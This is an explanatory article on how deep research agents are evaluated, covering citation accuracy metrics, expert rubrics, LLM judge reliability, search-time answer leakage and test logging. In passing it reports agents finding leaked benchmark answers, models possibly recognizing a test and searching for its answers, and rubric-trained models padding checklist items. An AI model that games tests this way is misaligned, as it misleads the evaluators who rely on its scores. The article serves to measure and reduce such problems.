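FACT uses a language model to extract each statement and the URL it cites. If several statements citing the same page describe the same fact, FACT keeps one. It then fetches the page, and a judge decides whether the text supports the statement.

*Citation accuracy* is the share of these pairs that pass, averaged over the tasks. A report without citations scores zero. FACT also counts the average number of supported citations per report. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) advises giving the reports' length alongside this count, because longer reports have room for more citations.

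These are some of the original results, from April and May 2025:

| System | RACE | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.9 | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI deep research | 47.0 | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 40.7 | 93.7% | 32.5 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 40.2 | 83.6% | 8.2 |
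| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 40.2 | 39.4% | 8.4 |

The last two systems have the same RACE score, although one has more than twice the citation accuracy of the other. RACE can't detect this difference because it removes the citations before grading. A good RACE score therefore means that the judge found the report thorough and well argued, but it is little evidence that the report's sources support it.

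### Citation recall and precision

FACT's citation accuracy is a form of citation precision. It doesn't measure citation recall, because it ignores statements that should have a citation but have none. This invented passage of ten sentences shows the difference:

| Sentence | Cites | What the cited pages show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. This section covers battery prices. | – | Needs no citation |
| 2. Car packs cost $100/kWh in 2025. | [1] | The price |
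| 3. Storage packs cost $80/kWh in 2025. | [2] | The price |
| 4. Lithium became cheaper in 2023. | [3] | The fall |
| 5. New factories caused most of the drop in pack prices. | [4] | New factories, but not their effect on prices |
| 6. Storage packs fell more than car packs in 2025. | [5][6] | One page gives each fall |
| 7. China makes most battery cells. | [7][8] | Page 7 confirms it; page 8 is about solar panels |
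| 8. Shipping adds 5% to the price. | – | Needs a citation |
| 9. Prices will fall again next year. | – | Needs a citation |
| 10. The next section covers chemistry. | – | Needs no citation |

Eight sentences need a citation, and the cited pages support five of them (sentences 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7), so citation recall is 5 out of 8, or 62.5%. Six of the passage's eight citations, all but [4] and [8], help to support their sentences, so citation precision is 6 out of 8, or 75%.

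A test that judges each page separately, like Onweller and colleagues', would also reject [5] and [6], lowering precision to 50% for the same passage.

A writer can also raise precision without doing better research. Deleting citation [4] but keeping the sentence raises precision from 75% to 86% and leaves recall at 62.5%, so a test should report both measures.

Neither measure shows whether a statement is true. *DREAM* (2026) treats factual correctness as a separate question, since sentence 8 could be true without a citation and sentence 2 could repeat a mistake from a web page.

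### Why citation tests disagree

On FACT, the four deep research products had a citation accuracy of 78% to 90%. In the later test by Onweller and colleagues, 39% to 77% of statements from leading models passed the fact check. The gap looks smaller across all the systems in *DeepResearch Bench*, whose citation accuracy ranged from 39% to 94%.

It is unlikely that models simply got worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 93.7% in FACT, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 51.8% in the later test. Differences between the tests are a better explanation:

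| | FACT | Onweller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Products and models from spring 2025 | Newer models with web search |
| Tasks | *DeepResearch Bench* | *DeepResearch Bench* and BrowseComp |
| Matching statements to citations | A language model extracts the pairs | A program also assigns a citation to uncited sentences before it |
| Page text | The text returned by a page reader | Possibly only the first 5,000 characters |
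| Standard | The page gives enough evidence for the statement | The page supports the facts, numbers and dates |

Assigning one citation to several sentences could have considerably lowered the later test's scores. The stricter standard would lower them further, because an otherwise correct sentence can fail because of one unsupported date.

Mistakes by FACT's judge probably change a system's score very little. On a sample of 100 pairs, the judge agreed with 96% of people's "support" decisions and 92% of their "not support" decisions. At those rates, a system whose true accuracy was 50% would score about 52%.

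Broken links may explain more. Rao and colleagues later found that 18.5% of the links in Gemini's reports didn't work, almost the same as the 18.6% of citations that had failed FACT. If all those links had already been broken and FACT had counted them as failures, almost every working page Gemini cited would have supported its statement, which seems implausible. More likely, some pages disappeared between the two studies or FACT left out pages it couldn't load.

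No study has run both methods on the same reports and saved pages. Until one does, neither range is a reliable estimate of how often today's research agents cite the wrong source.

### Checklists written by experts

RACE's judge writes its own criteria. In other tests, experts write a rubric that lists what a good report on a particular question should contain.

*ResearchRubrics* (2025) tests research agents on 101 tasks, using about 2,600 criteria. The criteria took more than 2,800 hours of work to produce. Google's and OpenAI's deep research products met less than 68% of them on average, mainly because they missed unstated needs and reasoned poorly about what they had found.

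*DRACO* (2026), Perplexity's test of research agents, has 100 tasks. One asks for an analysis of industrial automation in Saudi Arabia from 2015 to 2025. The report has to cover market size, the number of robots per 10,000 workers, government policy, and named contracts won by Siemens and ABB. It also has to draw three practical lessons for a sales representative.

The tasks started as real requests from Perplexity's users. The company sampled 1,000 requests from September and October 2025 that had led to a complaint or a poor rating. Language models removed personal details, made the requests more specific and filtered them. Experts then wrote an average of 39 criteria per task, about half of them on factual accuracy.

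Each criterion has a weight, and serious errors have negative weights. If the positive criteria in a rubric total 100 points, a report that earns 60 but makes a false claim with a 25-point penalty scores 35%. A dangerous medical recommendation can carry a 500-point penalty, which would reduce any report's score to zero.

When Perplexity published *DRACO* in February 2026, its own product had the best overall score, 70.5%. It earned 67.9% of the points for factual accuracy and 64.6% for citation quality. The citation score mostly reflects whether a report cites the primary sources the experts expected, so it isn't comparable with FACT's citation accuracy.

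Perplexity won a test it designed itself, which is a reason to doubt the result, but some of the design worked against it. The tasks came from requests that its own service had handled badly, and experts revised about 45% of them because Perplexity's system had scored above 90% on them. But the tasks still reflect what Perplexity's customers ask for, and its developers have had more practice with such requests than their rivals.

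Later results don't settle the ranking. In *DRBench Pro* (November 2026), OpenAI's o3 Deep Research covered more of the required content than Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. *DRACO* had found Perplexity well ahead of o3, but it tested a different Perplexity product, based on Claude Opus. According to *DRBench Pro*, comparisons between tests have to allow for differences in setup, model version and score definitions.

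#### What a checklist can miss

A rubric can leave out something important. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, argue that a question alone rarely reveals all the evidence a good answer needs. Their software instead collects evidence on a topic first, divides it into smaller questions, and then writes the research task and its rubric together.

They use these rubrics to train a model as well as to judge it. The rubric determines half of the model's reward, the format and the citations a fifth each, and the use of search tools a tenth. This is efficient but makes rubric scores harder to interpret, because a model trained on thousands of checklists may learn to include items that usually appear on checklists, whether or not the reader needs them. Testers can guard against this by having people who didn't write the rubric compare some of the reports directly.

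*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) argues that grading an agent's final report doesn't show how well the agent searched. Yu and colleagues make the same objection to short-answer tests.

### How well models grade reports

Reading a research report takes an expert 30 to 60 minutes, so nearly all tests of these reports use an LLM judge. To check RACE, its creators had three experts grade four agents' reports on each of the 50 Chinese tasks. When two reports were compared, RACE and the experts scored the same one higher 71.3% of the time. The experts agreed with one another 68.4% of the time.

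The paper also reports a correlation of 99.5% between RACE and the experts, but this compares only four averages, one for each agent. Even a simple request to score the report produced a correlation of 98.9%. On individual tasks, the correlation was about 60%, after the researchers had removed 13 tasks on which the experts disagreed badly. RACE is therefore much better at ranking systems over many tasks than at choosing between two reports on one question. The researchers didn't repeat this check for the English tasks.

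RACE's scores also call for caution because its judge and reference reports came from Gemini, and Gemini's research product ranked first. The experts' average scores followed nearly the same pattern, so bias toward Gemini probably didn't create the ranking, but it could have affected the gaps between scores.

*DRACO* shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Three judges gave these scores to the same systems:

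| System | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research (Opus 4.6) | 50.4 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 42.7 | 59.8 | 70.1 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 37.8 | 59.0 | 61.4 |
| OpenAI deep research (o3) | 31.7 | 52.1 | 49.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 31.9 | 46.7 | 58.7 |

Perplexity's score ranges from 50.4 to 75.5. When the same judge graded the reports again, scores typically varied by less than half a point, so repeated grading doesn't reveal this wide range.

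The paper describes the ranking as stable, which is true of the top four systems. But as judges, Gemini 3 Pro scored OpenAI's system 5 points above Claude Opus 4.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored it 9 points below. The Claude judge gave the two Claude models 10 to 12 points more than Gemini did, and gave no other system more than 5 extra points. This could mean that models favor writing like their own, though the judges also ran with different settings. Steel.dev's *DRACO* leaderboard sensibly includes notes on which judge produced the scores.

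*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) recommends checking a judge against at least 100 human-labeled examples and requiring a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.6. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. If guessing would be right half the time, RACE's 71.3% is a kappa of about 0.43 and the experts' 68.4% is about 0.37, both below the recommended minimum.

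Kappa for FACT's judge would be about 0.88 if half of the pairs were supported. People and models agree far more often on whether a page supports a sentence than on which of two reports is better. This is a reason for developers to give more weight to narrow checks and treat overall quality grades as a rough guide.

### Answers that leak onto the web

An agent with web access can find the test's answers, a problem called search-time contamination. Scale AI's *Search time Contamination* drew attention to it in 2025. An early detection method was to look for addresses on Hugging Face, where researchers often publish test data, but this misses copies on forums and study websites.

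Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three kinds of leak. The search results may include addresses connected with the test, a page may contain the question or its original context, or a page may contain the question and the answer. They mostly tested Tongyi DeepResearch on medical questions. Their counts give these shares of questions for which it found the answer on a page:

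| Test | Questions | Answer leaked |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 149 | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% |

Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA items, so the risk of an agent finding test answers online depends on the agent as well as the test.

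The paper says that leaks can raise scores by up to 4%, citing the questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 with no sign of a leak (20.8%). This is weak evidence, because the 77 questions may have been harder and the gap is small enough to be due to chance.

MedMCQA gives a better idea of the effect. The agent correctly answered about 95% of the questions with leaked answers, compared with 84% of those where only a suspicious address appeared. If it would also have scored 84% on the first group without the leaks, they raised its overall score by about 2.6 points.

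The known effect on BrowseComp is smaller. Anthropic improved its detection of "unintended solutions" and found three more in Claude Opus 4.6's single-agent run. Counting them as wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, nine more cases lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%.

An agent that finds a leaked answer can sometimes solve the question without it. In the multi-agent test of Opus 4.6, Anthropic found 11 solutions that involved leaked answers. When it blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still answered eight correctly.

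#### Models that recognize a test

BrowseComp's questions have an unusual style, so a model may recognize them and look for the test's answers instead of following the clues. Anthropic addressed this possibility in a separate 2026 report on BrowseComp.

Suspicious search results are poor evidence that a model has recognized a test. Wang and colleagues found such results, without any further leak, for 40% of the MedXpertQA questions. But their method flags sites such as GitHub, which a search engine can return for an ordinary query. A query that names the test is a much stronger sign, so testers need to read the agent's queries as well as the search results.

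A model may also remember an answer from its training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines whether search agents search for answers or only verify what they already know. Testers can partly check for this by running the same questions with search turned off.

#### Reducing leaks

*Search time Contamination* recommends that developers filter out known sources of answers and report how they did it. DeepResearch Bench II, a later test of written reports, is based on expert articles and blocks those articles. If a report cites one of them to meet a criterion, that criterion scores −1.

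Wang and colleagues recommend isolated test environments, visible search records, and private or newly written questions. Private questions are harder to leak, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes. A good compromise is to publish old questions when new ones replace them, along with the full records of earlier runs.

### What a test log should record

A tester who has only the final report can't tell whether an agent found a leaked answer, misread a page or received the wrong text. Ding and colleagues include a reporting checklist that connects each missing record to the kind of failure it could hide. For a research agent, the log should contain at least the following:

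| Record | What it helps to explain |
|---|---|
| Every query and tool call, with the time | Whether the agent searched well or looked for the test itself |
| The results, in their original order | Whether the search service found the right page |
| A copy of each page and the exact text the model received | Whether the page, the extraction or the model caused an error |
| The page's publication date and the date of access | Whether the evidence was out of date |
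| Versions and settings of the model, instructions, search service, page reader and judge | Why two runs gave different scores |
| The final report and the grade for each criterion | Whether another judge agrees |

An entry for one page could look like this:

```json
{
  "run": "battery-prices-02",
  "accessed": "2026-12-01T09:14:22Z",
  "model": "example-model-2026-11",
  "search_service": "example-search-4.2",
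  "query": "storage battery price per kWh 2025",
  "rank": 3,
  "url": "https://example.org/packs",
  "published": "2026-03-04",
  "saved_page": "pages/packs.html",
  "text_given_to_model": "Storage packs cost $90/kWh in 2025."
}
```

If the saved page contains a correction to $80, the tester can see that the page reader dropped the correction. Saved pages can raise copyright and privacy problems, so a public version of the log may have to replace the full pages with short passages and fingerprints of those pages.

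The log should cover several attempts at each task. Wattamwar and colleagues describe an agent that succeeded at least once in three attempts on 97% of tasks, but succeeded all three times on only about 34%. An agent with a 70% chance of success on each independent attempt would produce these rates. A developer who reported only the best of three attempts at each task would make the agent look almost perfect.

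#### The Evaluation Context Protocol

Each framework for building agents keeps its records differently, so testers often have to write new software for each one. Wattamwar and colleagues propose a common format, the Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP). It would standardize how testers inspect what agents did, much as MCP standardizes how agents use tools.

The testing software and the agent exchange JSON-RPC messages, the format MCP also uses. The software starts the agent with `agent/initialize`, runs each turn with `agent/step` and clears the agent's memory between tasks with `agent/reset`. After each step, the agent returns its visible answer, its tool calls, an explanation of its decisions and, optionally, logs. Because the tool calls are included, a test can fail an agent that gives the right answer without making a required search.

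The present version of ECP has no dedicated field for the result of a tool call, which is a serious gap for web research. A tool call contains the tool's name and the arguments, such as the query, so a tester could see that the agent had searched for battery prices but not what the search returned. The agent's explanation doesn't fill the gap, because it may not match what happened.

ECP is still experimental. Its developers have connected it to four agent frameworks, but they have no evidence yet that it catches more faults than checking the final answer, or that independent versions work together. They suggest structured tool results as a possible addition. With structured results and saved page text, a tester could check a citation against what the agent read.
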